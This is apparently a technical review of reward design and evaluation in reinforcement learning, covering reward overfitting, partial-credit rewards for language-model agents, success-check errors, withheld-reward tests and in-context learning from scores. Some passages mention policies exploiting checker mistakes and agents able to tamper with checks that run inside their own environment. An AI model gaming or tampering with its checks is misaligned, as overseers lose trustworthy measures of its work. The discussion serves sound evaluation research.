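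Their test task was the small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. They scored every agent by the number of steps on which it was fed, whatever reward it had trained on. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions in every setting and ranked the functions by their agents' scores. They compared the rankings from different settings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of only 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

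Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 reward functions written by people, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. The most extreme reward function led to 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm and 107 fed steps with another. In 30 further runs, the difference was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

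The 30 people who designed rewards for this task came from four US research universities and included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. To count as experts, they needed to have done research with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They were paid $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the other 18 had a four-by-four grid.

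Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Almost all of them (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward. To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each person's reward functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a final choice as overfit if, with any of the three, another of the person's attempts beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least when food and water were close together, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The threshold was fairly low, at four extra fed steps in a 200-step episode, but some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

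The participants' comments suggest why their rewards went wrong. Most (83%) ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a matching number. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises that total.

These people wrote their rewards by hand, but later systems write them automatically. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes one such system, called Eureka. A language model writes candidate reward functions, the system trains a policy with each, and the model revises the candidate whose policy did best on the task's own metric. The resulting rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. Ranking by the task metric guards against a reward that looks sensible but trains the wrong behaviour. It does not by itself prevent overfitting, because a reward chosen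 for its results with one learning set-up may do badly with another.

### Partial credit for language-model agents

Some developers of language-model agents now train and score them in much the same way. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to do command-line tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. After each attempt, a script runs a set of checks on the result, and the reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, but the model does not receive it as text. Yang and colleagues call the reward dense because it has many possible values, although it arrives only at the end of the attempt.

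Dividing the number of passed checks by 20 on every task gives tasks with more checks more weight. The median training task has four checks, so solving it earns 0.2, while passing 10 of 20 checks on a larger task earns 0.5 without solving it. The average reward therefore doesn't measure the share of tasks completed.

Yang and colleagues report the share of tasks fully resolved on two of their three benchmarks. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the original model resolved 43.8%, a version trained on example solutions resolved 49.4%, and reinforcement learning from that version raised the figure to 64.0%. On the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, the figures for the same three stages were 20.0%, 28.3% and 38.0%. The third benchmark itself gives partial credit, so the final model's average score of 27.9 is not the percentage of tasks it completed.

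Reward and success also moved differently during training. The average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36. The model resolved between 55.1% and 57.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks from step 20 to step 60, then 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. Someone watching only the reward might have stopped training too early. Yang and colleagues think the model was changing which checks it passed without passing more of them. However, the benchmark tasks were not the training tasks, and the 64.0% is the best of several checkpoints. The late rise is about six tasks, and repeated evaluations of one checkpoint normally differ by about three.

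An earlier run used a binary reward, 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. It improved the original model from 43.8% to 47.2%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for the main run. But the binary run also used different training tasks and a weaker starting model, and its critic, a second network that predicts the final reward, was not trained in advance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the reward because of these differences.

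Another of their runs kept the partial-credit reward and the training tasks but replaced the critic with comparisons between repeated attempts at the same task. Its agent solved 51.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks at both step 10 and step 20, compared with 56.2% for the main run at step 10. Two checkpoints are little evidence, but they suggest that the reward alone did not produce the gain. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that how well a reward works depends on the learning algorithm.

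### Errors in the success check

A success rate is only as reliable as the check that decides what counts as success. In robot simulators this check is usually a goal predicate, which Wan and colleagues define as a true-or-false test on the final state. A predicate might test whether a cup is inside a drawer. A simulator stores the cup's exact position, but a real robot can only estimate it, so goal predicates are used mostly in simulation. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, reports the fraction of episodes that satisfy its predicates.

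A predicate that checks only the final state ignores how the robot got there, so the cup test would accept a run in which the arm smashed a plate. Some benchmarks therefore check safety separately, and Wan and colleagues report that, across these benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. NormGym's joint score serves a similar purpose, and without it the progress reward would have looked like a plain improvement.

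Checks can also reject good work. Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 automatically generated tasks, giving the most weight to whether the checks matched the instructions. A mismatch can penalise an agent for missing a requirement it was never told about. The first pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and found the rest borderline. The researchers then repaired many of the instructions. The audit also looked for checks that were too weak, but the checks still run inside the computer environment that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

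To see how such errors affect a reported result, let s be the true success rate, a the share of failures that the check accepts and b the share of successes that it rejects. The measured success rate is then

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

If s is 40%, a is 5% and b is zero, the measured rate is 43%. Suppose that under a new training reward, more of the policy's failures are of the kind the check accepts, and a rises to 20%. The measured rate rises to 52%, although the policy still completes the task 40% of the time.

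Readers can rarely make this correction, because benchmarks report the check's error rate far less often than the policy's success rate. Wan and colleagues mention one exception, Provael, a tool that tests whether attacks can push a robot into unsafe regions. It prints its check's false-positive rate beside each result. For the one policy measured so far, the check reported an unsafe outcome in two of 50 runs with no attack.

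The problem is worse when the check also supplies the sparse reward in training, as it does in many robot experiments. Training can then teach the policy to exploit the check's mistakes, and removing the shaping reward at evaluation would not expose this because the same check produces the score. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such exploitation in language models on reasoning tasks, but not yet in robot policies.

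They propose reporting the check's false positives and false negatives separately, and measuring both on attempts from the start and the end of training. They also suggest scoring the first and last versions of a policy with a panel of other checks not used in its training. Dividing the panel's gain by the training check's gain estimates how much of the improvement is real. If success rises by 30 points on the training check and by 12 on the panel, an estimated 40% of the reported gain is real.

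## Agents that take the reward as an input

When a policy receives the shaping reward as an input, withholding that reward at evaluation may or may not lower its performance, and either result has more than one possible cause.

### Hubinger's proposal

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent that receives its last reward as part of its observation, then altering that reward at test so that it no longer matched the training reward. Researchers would measure how well the agent did by both the original reward and the altered one. Hubinger recommended a network with memory, so that the agent could keep track of its rewards over several steps.

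The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives the reward, and before each choice the other receives the reward that each available action would bring.

Hubinger wanted to find out whether an agent holds its goal internally or takes it from its environment, in this case from the reward signal. When the reward is altered, an agent that holds its goal internally should still do well by the original reward or, if the strange input disrupts it, do badly by both rewards. An agent that takes its goal from the signal should do well by the altered reward and badly by the original. Hubinger was most interested in this last result and in what kind of training would produce it.

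Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a visible goal at one end, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. In training it receives +1 after each step towards the goal and −1 after each step away. The evaluator then freezes the policy and tries three signals in place of this reward. The table shows the expected behaviour of three policies that all reach the goal in training.

| Policy | Signs reversed | 0 at every step | −1 at every step |
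|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal it sees | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Keeps going after +1, otherwise turns round | Walks to the empty end | Paces | Paces |
| Works out how to receive the most reward | Walks to the empty end | Has no preference | Reaches the goal, if it knows that this ends the episode |

A constant penalty is therefore a poor way to detect an agent that plans for reward, since such an agent also does best by finishing early. Setting the reward to zero removes that incentive, and reversing its sign gives the agent a reason to walk the wrong way.

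Walking to the empty end would still not prove that an agent values reward for its own sake. The reward always matched the goal's position in training, so the agent may have learned to use the reward as the better guide to where the goal is.

No published study seems to have run Hubinger's full comparison, and no one seems to have trained an agent with a shaping reward among its inputs and then tested it with a constant penalty in place of that reward. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

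### What a policy can learn from rewards alone

A shaping reward can contain enough information to guide an agent by itself. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only inputs are their past rewards and actions. They wanted the policies to keep working when an environment's appearance changes but its rules and rewards do not, as when a racing game gets new graphics.

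The simplest example is a point on a line whose reward is minus its distance from the origin. A reward of −3 means that the point is at 3 or −3, and the change in reward after a known step shows which. If the point steps left and the reward rises to −2, it started at 3 and needs two more steps left to reach the origin. If the reward falls to −4, it started at −3 and should turn round.

A constant penalty removes both pieces of information, but what the agent then does depends on details that training never tested. Suppose one policy turns round unless the reward has just risen, and another turns round only if the reward has just fallen. The two behave identically in training, because every step before the goal on this line either raises or lowers the reward. Under a constant penalty, the reward never changes. From a distance of 3, an agent following the first policy turns round after every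 step and never reaches the goal. An agent following the second keeps walking in its initial direction, so it reaches the goal half the time if it chose that direction at random. Both policies depend entirely on the reward, yet their success rates are 0% and 50%, so the size of the drop in success is a poor measure of how much a policy relies on its reward input.

On a flat surface, one reward reading narrows the agent's possible positions to a circle around the goal. A reading from a second position usually narrows them to two points, and a third determines which is correct, so the agent has to make at least two exploratory moves before it can head straight for the goal. This method, which navigators call trilateration, takes at least D + 1 independent readings in D dimensions. Byrd and colleagues also cite Takens's theorem that a history of 2D + 1 readings is in principle enough to reconstruct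 the state if the reward varies smoothly with it.

The researchers tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using policies with a recurrent network to remember earlier rewards and actions. These policies earned 95% as much reward as policies with access to the state at moving a point to a target on a plane, 66% as much at balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% as much at driving round a track. The car occasionally left the centre of the track, which changed its reward, and then corrected its course.

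These policies were trained with both the reward and a penalty for departing from the actions of an expert policy that could observe the environment. The penalty helped only a little for the point and the pole. It helped much more for the car, because when the car left the track, the episode ended and the policy lost the rewards it needed to learn from. The finished policies ran without the expert.

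Learning of this kind requires a dense reward. If the agent receives a reward only at the goal, its reward input is the same at every step before then, as it would be under a constant penalty. The racing game's own reward was too sparse, so the researchers replaced it with exp(−d) × cos θ, where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. This reward falls if the car drifts away from the waypoint or points the wrong way.

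Reward-only policies did worse as the number of dimensions grew. They reached 98.7% of the maximum reward for moving the point to its target in one dimension, 97.1% in two, 95.9% in three, 88.1% in four, 86.0% in five and 57.2% in six. Policies with access to the state stayed above 99% throughout. The reward-only policies had a history of fixed length, so they had the same number of readings to work with in six dimensions as in one. A progress reward could thus be almost enough to guide a wheeled robot across a floor, but would be much less informative about the position of an arm with many joints.

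Byrd and colleagues showed that a policy can steer by rewards when it has no other input, but they did not withhold the reward or replace it with a constant. A policy that also receives its position might ignore the rewards. A reward-only policy would still make a good control for the withheld-reward test, because replacing its reward with a constant would leave it with no information about where it is. If it still completed the task as often as before, the task would be too easy for the test to detect anything.

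One of their checks also shows why matched runs matter. They changed the colours of the display, which cannot affect a policy that receives no images, but the car's average reward over 50 trials fell from 775 to 716. Chance can explain the difference because individual trials varied so much, with standard deviations of 225 and 264. An evaluator who compared unmatched runs with and without the shaping reward could mistake a gap of this size for an effect of that reward.

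### Rewards that identify the task

Duan and colleagues' network is an early example of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can work out a new one from its observations and rewards. Such an agent uses the reward as evidence of what the task is, so failing when the reward is withheld does not necessarily mean the agent is defective.

Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, removed the reward from the observations of such an agent. In one of their environments, Rooms-3, the agent passes through three small rooms in a row, each with a goal in one corner. It observes its own position but not the goals, and it must find them in order. It gets a reward of 1 once per episode for reaching each of the first two goals, 1 for every step it stays at the last goal, and −0.1 on all other steps. The goals stay in place for a second episode,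 so a good agent searches for them in the first episode and walks straight to them in the second.

The agent earned an average return of 156.2 with the reward in its observations and 11.5 without it. Since the agent loses 0.1 on every step that does not earn 1, it must still have reached some goals to keep its return above zero.

Even a perfect agent would do badly without the reward, because it could not tell when it had found the last goal. If all four corners are equally likely, an agent that picks one and waits there earns an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175 per step, compared with 1 for an agent that has found the right corner. The drop in return shows that the task required information carried by the reward, which was already clear from the environment's design.

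Rimon and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they removed the reward from an already trained agent or trained a new agent without it. They report the result among ablations of their training method, which suggests that they trained a new one. If so, the result shows what an agent can learn without rewards, but it does not show how an agent trained with rewards would respond to losing them.

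The same question arises for MetaSTAR, a system that Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*. It trains only on stored data, and at each step it observes the current state and the previous reward. The researchers compared it with a variant that did not receive the previous reward. They appear to have trained this variant separately, though they do not say so.

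They used three tasks. In two, a simulated running robot had to match a hidden target speed, with dense rewards in one version and sparse rewards in the other. In the third, a point had to find a hidden goal on a half-circle and received a reward only near it. The variant did worse on all three. On the half-circle, the drop in performance was small when the agents could use recorded data from the test task, but substantial when they had to gather their own.

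Qian and colleagues point out that even a sparse reward is informative most of the time. On the half-circle, a reward of zero shows that the goal is not nearby. If an evaluator withholds the reward by replacing it with zero everywhere, the agent gets false evidence when it reaches the goal. It may reasonably conclude from its training that the goal is elsewhere, and move on. A failure in this test could therefore come from the false evidence, so it would not show what the agent does with no evidence.

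This kind of edit is easy with transformers because the record of past rewards is part of their input. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. In one set of tasks, the agent has to find a hidden reward in a five-by-five grid. It receives a record of another agent's exploration instead of exploring the grid itself, and then has to choose actions from a new starting point. Each entry in the record lists a state, an action, the next state and the reward. In training, the agent learned to predict the best action for each starting point, over many grids with different reward locations.

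The transformer came close to the maximum return when its record contained a single reward. It took a shortcut instead of retracing the recorded route in more than 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% for a chance policy. Its weights did not change during these tests, so its only information about the reward's location came from the record.

In a record with one reward, setting the rewards to zero would change a single number. The path through the grid would stay the same, which can't be guaranteed when an agent collects its own rewards, because a changed reward can lead it somewhere new. If the transformer then failed to reach the goal, the evaluator could attribute the failure to that number. The natural explanation would be that the transformer could no longer locate its goal, since the edited record shows an ordinary empty cell there.

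An evaluator would also need to know how well an agent could do by searching blindly. Fang and Rajan tested the transformer from starting points at least six steps from the reward and gave it 15 steps. From a corner of the grid, only six cells are that far away, and an agent can visit all of them within 12 steps. An agent starting there could reach the reward every time by searching the opposite corner, without knowing where the reward was, so the time it took to get there would be more informative than its success rate.

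### Training with the signal used at test

Robot designers often face the withheld-reward problem in practice. Laboratory instruments can measure how far a robot's hand is from its target and supply a shaping reward, but outside the laboratory the robot may receive only a signal that it has finished.

Zhao, Nagabandi and colleagues (2020), in *MELD*, trained a robot arm to plug an Ethernet cable into a router whose position and angle varied from task to task. The robot used two cameras and kept a running estimate of both its situation and its task. During training, its reward was based on the distance between the cable and the correct port, but in the test it was rewarded only for a successful connection. After eight hours of training on 20 tasks, it succeeded in 90% of trials on ten new tasks.

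The researchers avoided the problem of withholding the shaped reward at test time by training two agents. One received the shaped reward as an input. They added its experience to the training data of the other, which received only the sparse signal. During training, the sparse-signal agent's internal model had to predict the shaped reward, and so did its critic, which estimates future rewards. The sparse-signal agent controlled the robot in the test, where it received the same kind of input as in training, so it did not have to cope with losing the shaped reward as an input.

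In a simulated version of the task, a robot arm has to press the correct button on a panel. The agent with the shaped input went directly to the correct button, because it could tell from the shaped reward almost at once which one it was. The sparse-signal agent tried the buttons in turn until one gave a reward, then went straight to that button in the next episode. If the researchers had cut off the first agent's shaped input, it probably would not have known how to search, because it had never needed to.

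Zhao and colleagues' method suggests that, in general, designers should use the shaping reward to adjust the policy's weights but give the policy only inputs that will still be available after training. Withholding the shaping reward at evaluation then removes none of the policy's inputs.

Another approach is to keep the reward input but fix its value. *Scaling Vision-and-Language Navigation With Offline RL* (Bundele, Bhupati and colleagues, 2024) does this with agents that follow written directions through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. A typical instruction is to go upstairs, pass the piano and stop at a particular wall decoration. Good demonstrations are expensive, so the researchers wanted to train on flawed routes, which they made by adding errors to an existing navigation agent's choices.

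At each step of training, the agent received a reward token that was positive if the recorded step led towards the goal, negative if it led away, and zero if the right choice was to stop. The agent learned to predict the recorded step from the instruction, the view and the token. Because the token marked bad steps, the agent could learn from them without imitating them later.

At test, the system did not know where the goal was and so could not calculate real progress. Bundele and colleagues instead supplied the token for the best behaviour. The token then served as an instruction to take the kind of step that had led towards the goal in training, rather than a record of what the agent had just done. Adding reward tokens raised performance by about 10–15% on average across most of their datasets. The gain was about 40% for one agent trained on routes from a random policy, where good and bad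 steps were most mixed.

These agents worked well with a fixed signal that no longer tracked their progress, so fixing the signal does not necessarily disable a policy that takes reward as an input. The signal can still affect the policy, since by design a negative token would steer the same agent away from its goal. An evaluator who tried only the favourable value might wrongly conclude that the input had no influence.

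### Constants the policy has never met

An agent may fail under a constant penalty because it never received that value in training. Training adjusts a network's responses only to the inputs it receives, so its response to inputs far outside their range is arbitrary. If the reward input always lay between 0 and 1 in training, a value of −1 could put the network in a state it has never been in, and the agent might perform badly even if it had made no use of the reward before. Hubinger allowed for this by predicting that an agent might do badly on both the original and the altered reward.

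The simplest precaution is to try several constants from the range of rewards used in training. In the original five-cell corridor, which had no penalty for stepping back, the agent received 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away, so it saw both values in training. A policy that continues only while its last reward was positive would complete the walk with a constant 1 and fail with a constant 0. Testing both therefore reveals a dependence on the reward that either test alone could hide or exaggerate.

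Another option is to replace the reward input with its average from training. This works best for rewards that vary smoothly, such as a distance, because the agent will usually have received values near the average. It can fail for rewards with only a few possible values. If an agent received +1 on 90% of training steps and −1 on the rest, the average is 0.8, a value it never received.

Shuffled rewards avoid this difficulty, since every value comes from real experience. The evaluator feeds the agent a sequence of rewards with the usual mix of values but no connection to its actions. A skilled agent that walks straight to its goal receives only +1 until it arrives, so shuffling the rewards from that episode changes nothing. Rewards from other episodes work better, including some from earlier in training, when the agent still made mistakes.

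Even borrowed rewards can produce unfamiliar combinations. In the corridor with a goal at either end, where each step away from the goal gives −1, the agent may receive −1 just after a step that visibly brought it closer. Both the reward and the view occurred in training, but never together. No replacement can avoid this completely, because the test is meant to break the link between the reward and the situation.

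A designer can instead prepare the agent during training by hiding the reward on randomly chosen steps or for whole episodes. An extra input should mark the reward as missing, so that the agent can distinguish a missing reward from a reward of zero. This marker also solves the problem of the hidden goal on the half-circle, where a reward of zero is evidence that the goal is elsewhere. But this reward dropout trains the agent to manage without the reward. The agent's success would show that this new policy does not need the input, and would reveal little about a policy that had always received it.

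Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward. An evaluator could increase the noise step by step. A policy that uses the reward as a guide should get gradually worse as the signal becomes less reliable. But one that performs well under moderate noise and then collapses when the values leave their usual range is more likely to be failing because the input is unfamiliar. So far, these precautions seem to rest on reasoning like this rather than on published comparisons between them.

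### Progress that shows through other observations

The opposite error is to remove the reward but leave the same information elsewhere in the agent's input. Agents in the NormGym benchmark, for example, could see the length of the shortest path to their goal, which was used to calculate the progress reward. If they had also received the reward as an input, they could have passed the test by relying on the path length when the reward was withheld.

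A leak can also be less obvious. Byrd and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 samples to estimate the pole-balancing reward from images, then gave its estimates to a reward-only policy in place of real rewards. The policy scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true reward. They also trained a network to estimate the full state from the same number of images, and gave its estimates to a policy that normally received the true state. That policy's score fell from 915 to 189, about the same as random actions.

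The experiment shows that a single number can be much easier to extract from images than a complete description of the situation. A large policy with camera images might estimate the shaping reward inside its own network and continue to follow that estimate after the evaluator removes the real reward.

Recorded data can also reveal the goal, which may explain why losing the previous reward made little difference to the MetaSTAR variant on the half-circle when it had such data to consult. Qian and colleagues collected each task's data from an agent that was learning that task. As that agent improved, it would have spent more time near the goal, so its positions alone would show roughly where the goal was. An agent that had to explore for itself would not have had this information.

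How much an agent needs its own experience also depends on whether it can observe the goal. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that receives the current state, its previous action, its previous reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. Its memory is a small network that keeps adjusting during the test, while the weights from the main training stay fixed. They compared the agent's performance with these adjustments on and off.

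Switching off the memory adjustments made almost no difference on a set of robot-arm tasks where the observation included the goal's coordinates. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, it greatly reduced success in the first episode, and the agent still performed worse after 25 episodes. Removing only the reward would probably produce a similar pattern, with little effect when the goal is visible. This is an extrapolation, because switching off the memory adjustments also affects how the agent uses past states and actions.

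A maze in the same study shows that an agent can depend on its memory adjustments without depending on the reward input. The only reward is +1 at the goal, where the episode ends, so the reward input is already zero during the search and replacing it with zeros would change nothing there. But switching off the memory adjustments caused a large drop in success. The agent must have been using its memory of where it had been, which it could keep without any informative reward.

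Before running the test, evaluators can check whether the policy's other inputs reveal the shaping reward. They can train a separate network to predict the reward from everything else the policy receives, including its earlier observations and actions. If the predictions are accurate on new episodes, removing the reward input does not remove the information. Inaccurate predictions are weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a larger network or one trained on more data might predict the reward accurately.

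The right response to a leak depends on its form. An evaluator can hide a path length or a displayed score and leave the task intact. Hiding the goal would often make the task impossible, and an agent that can see both itself and the goal can always work out whether it is getting closer. A policy that does this is acceptable, because the shaping reward was partly meant to teach the agent to judge its progress from the goal's position.

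## Language models shown rewards in their prompts

A language model may do better on its next attempt when its prompt lists its past attempts with their rewards, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Fang and Rajan trained their small transformer to use such records, whereas the experiments below used ready-made, general-purpose models.

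Withholding the reward here means editing the prompt. Suppose a model has written three programs that pass 20%, 90% and 50% of their tests. An evaluator could show it any of these records:

| Scores in the prompt | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Deleted | none | none | none |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random (one example) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

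Replacing the scores with zeros, unlike deleting them, wrongly marks every program as a failure. Flipped scores still distinguish better programs from worse ones, so a model that can recognise good code might notice the inversion and use the scores anyway. Random scores contain no information about the programs, but the model isn't warned of this.

### Evidence that the reward matters

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models improve when they see their earlier attempts and rewards. The prompt contained as many past attempts as would fit, with the word "Reward" before each score. In the main version, the instructions alternated between asking for an answer completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that would earn a higher reward.

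One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. GPT-4.1 itself set the rewards by judging after each step whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, giving 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". A separate program checked the answers, but its results never entered the prompt. The model solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts and 47% for a method in which the model revised its answers using its own written criticism.

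GPT-4.1 mini did 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that gives up to 100 points for completing subgoals. Its best scores averaged 88, compared with 75 for independent attempts and 83 for written self-criticism. In a third test, GPT-4.1 wrote four-paragraph passages that included set sentences and received its own ratings of the passages' coherence.

Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards mattered by setting them all to zero in one condition. In another, they removed the rewards and always asked for a different answer. Performance fell without real rewards, and the condition that only asked for different answers did significantly worse than the full method. They present these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the drop.

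Neither condition isolates the effect of the reward. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 10 = 3, because (9 − 3) × 4 = 24. Setting every reward to zero marks that step as a dead end. Asking for an answer that differs in every step also discourages the model from reusing that step. A cleaner comparison would delete the scores and change the rest of the prompt as little as possible. In ScienceWorld, the evaluator would also have to remove the line stating whether each attempt succeeded or failed.

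### Why a best-so-far curve rises

Song and colleagues' main graph of these conditions shows the best result so far. Such a curve can never fall, and it rises with luck alone. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems in a single attempt. If it had a 6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of the problems. They actually solved 49%, presumably because the model had almost no chance on many of the problems.

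Remembering past attempts raises the curve further, even without rewards. If a lock has 20 possible codes, someone who guesses at random has a 64% chance of trying the right one within 20 attempts, while someone who never repeats a guess is certain to try it. The second person's chance of being right on any particular attempt, judged before the first guess, is still 5%. A graph of the best result so far would therefore climb to 100%, while a graph of the current attempt would stay flat at 5%.

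Song and colleagues' condition without rewards partly controls for this, because the model could still see its earlier answers. They also published curves for the current attempt. A model can raise these by copying its best earlier answer, but copying doesn't raise the best-so-far curve, so the two are most informative together.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that scores can teach a model something. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and tried to reproduce their abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt recovered. The model reached a reward of 0.59 over 200 attempts, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.45 to 0.46 for methods based on written self-criticism. Its own judgement was a poor substitute for the score because it could not have remembered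 these abstracts from training.

The measure does not penalise extra words, so an abstract can score higher by being longer. A control with deleted or shuffled scores would show whether the abstracts would have drifted in that direction anyway.

Song and colleagues also measured the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, which control how strongly each part of a prompt influences the output. They randomly labelled past attempts with a reward of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt was significantly correlated with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The rewards clearly affect the model's internal processing, but this does not show that they improve its answers.

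### Evidence that the reward hardly matters

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that models improved about as much without true rewards as with them. The paper is also listed as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*. Its abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the paper describes three. In two of them, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, models write short Python programs, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The third is ScienceWorld.

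In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B attempted each of 40 tasks from each coding benchmark 50 times, and each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks ten times. Each coding prompt contained up to ten randomly chosen earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues compared true, flipped, random and deleted rewards with independent attempts.

All four versions with earlier attempts in the prompt did better than independent attempts. On the coding tasks, results were slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. The table shows the average advantage of true rewards on the final attempt, in percentage points for coding and simulator points for ScienceWorld, with 95% confidence intervals.

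| Benchmark | Over random rewards | Over deleted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include useful effects, such as a gain of 13 percentage points on HumanEval+. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe the results as indistinguishable and do not claim to have proved that the reward has no effect.

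They also tested six models with a fixed set of five earlier attempts, so that only the scores differed between conditions. Each model tried 30 problems from each coding benchmark, giving 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the model did no better with the earlier attempts than with independent sampling. In 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. In the other 14, it improved and did best with true rewards.

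That last number is hard to interpret because the classification treats a tie as evidence that the reward made no difference. If the reward had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would come first by luck in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. The actual count is much lower, which suggests that many scores tied.

A test of copying is more informative. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs and sampled 500 new ones in each condition. Without the earlier programs in its prompt, the model reproduced one of them 16.3% of the time. Showing them without scores raised this rate to 34.3%, and the rate for the worst program from 0.7% to 3.1%. Adding true scores lowered the worst program's rate to 2.5% and raised the best program's from 1.8% to 3.0%. These changes were in the right direction, but moving the best program to the end of the list had a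 much larger effect, raising its rate to about 13%.

Kwon and colleagues then altered the earlier attempts. On MBPP, the average score was 0.245 with the original attempts. It was 0.243 when their middle lines were reordered, 0.251 when lines from different attempts were mixed together, and 0.242 when a stray token caused a syntax error. Replacing them with attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. The attempts therefore seem to have had to be relevant to the problem, but not to be working programs.

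The ScienceWorld results support that explanation less well. The average was −42.2 with real attempts, −38.6 with reordered ones and −43.0 with attempts at a different task, so relevance made little difference. This comparison also lacks a condition with no earlier attempts, so it cannot rule out that damaged attempts scored as well as real ones because neither helped.

### Why the studies disagree

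Both studies used ScienceWorld, so the choice of task can't fully explain the difference between them, but it may explain part of the difference on the other tasks. In the Game of 24, a reward for each step can identify a useful start to a failed answer. In the coding tasks, one score covers a whole program, and the model can often judge the program by reading it.

The studies also differed in how they changed the prompts and measured the results. Song and colleagues either replaced the rewards with zeros, which can mislead a model, or removed them and changed the instructions too. In one condition, Kwon and colleagues only deleted the rewards, which better tests whether the model needs them. They plotted the score of each attempt, whereas Song and colleagues emphasised the best score so far. This difference matters because a reward could help a model find one excellent answer without raising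 its average score much.

The number of past attempts shown to the model may also matter. Kwon and colleagues allowed 50 coding attempts, as many as GPT-4.1 had in the Game of 24, but showed at most ten at a time. Song and colleagues found that performance fell when they showed only the last three. A model that sees a small random sample of its past attempts is less able to work out what earns a high score.

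Kwon and colleagues' coding prompt described the scores as test results and asked only for code. Song and colleagues told the model to seek higher rewards and, in the Game of 24, had it write out its steps. Such details seem to matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced ScienceWorld's numbers with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did hurt performance. When they let the model write a short thought before its code, it copied the best program 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, a much wider gap than without the thought. Flipping the scores in that condition would show whether the thought helped the model use the scores or recognise good code without them.

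Finally, the main experiments used different models. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters, and larger models may use scores better. The models in the two studies date from 2024 to early 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the reward edits on the strongest models of late 2026.

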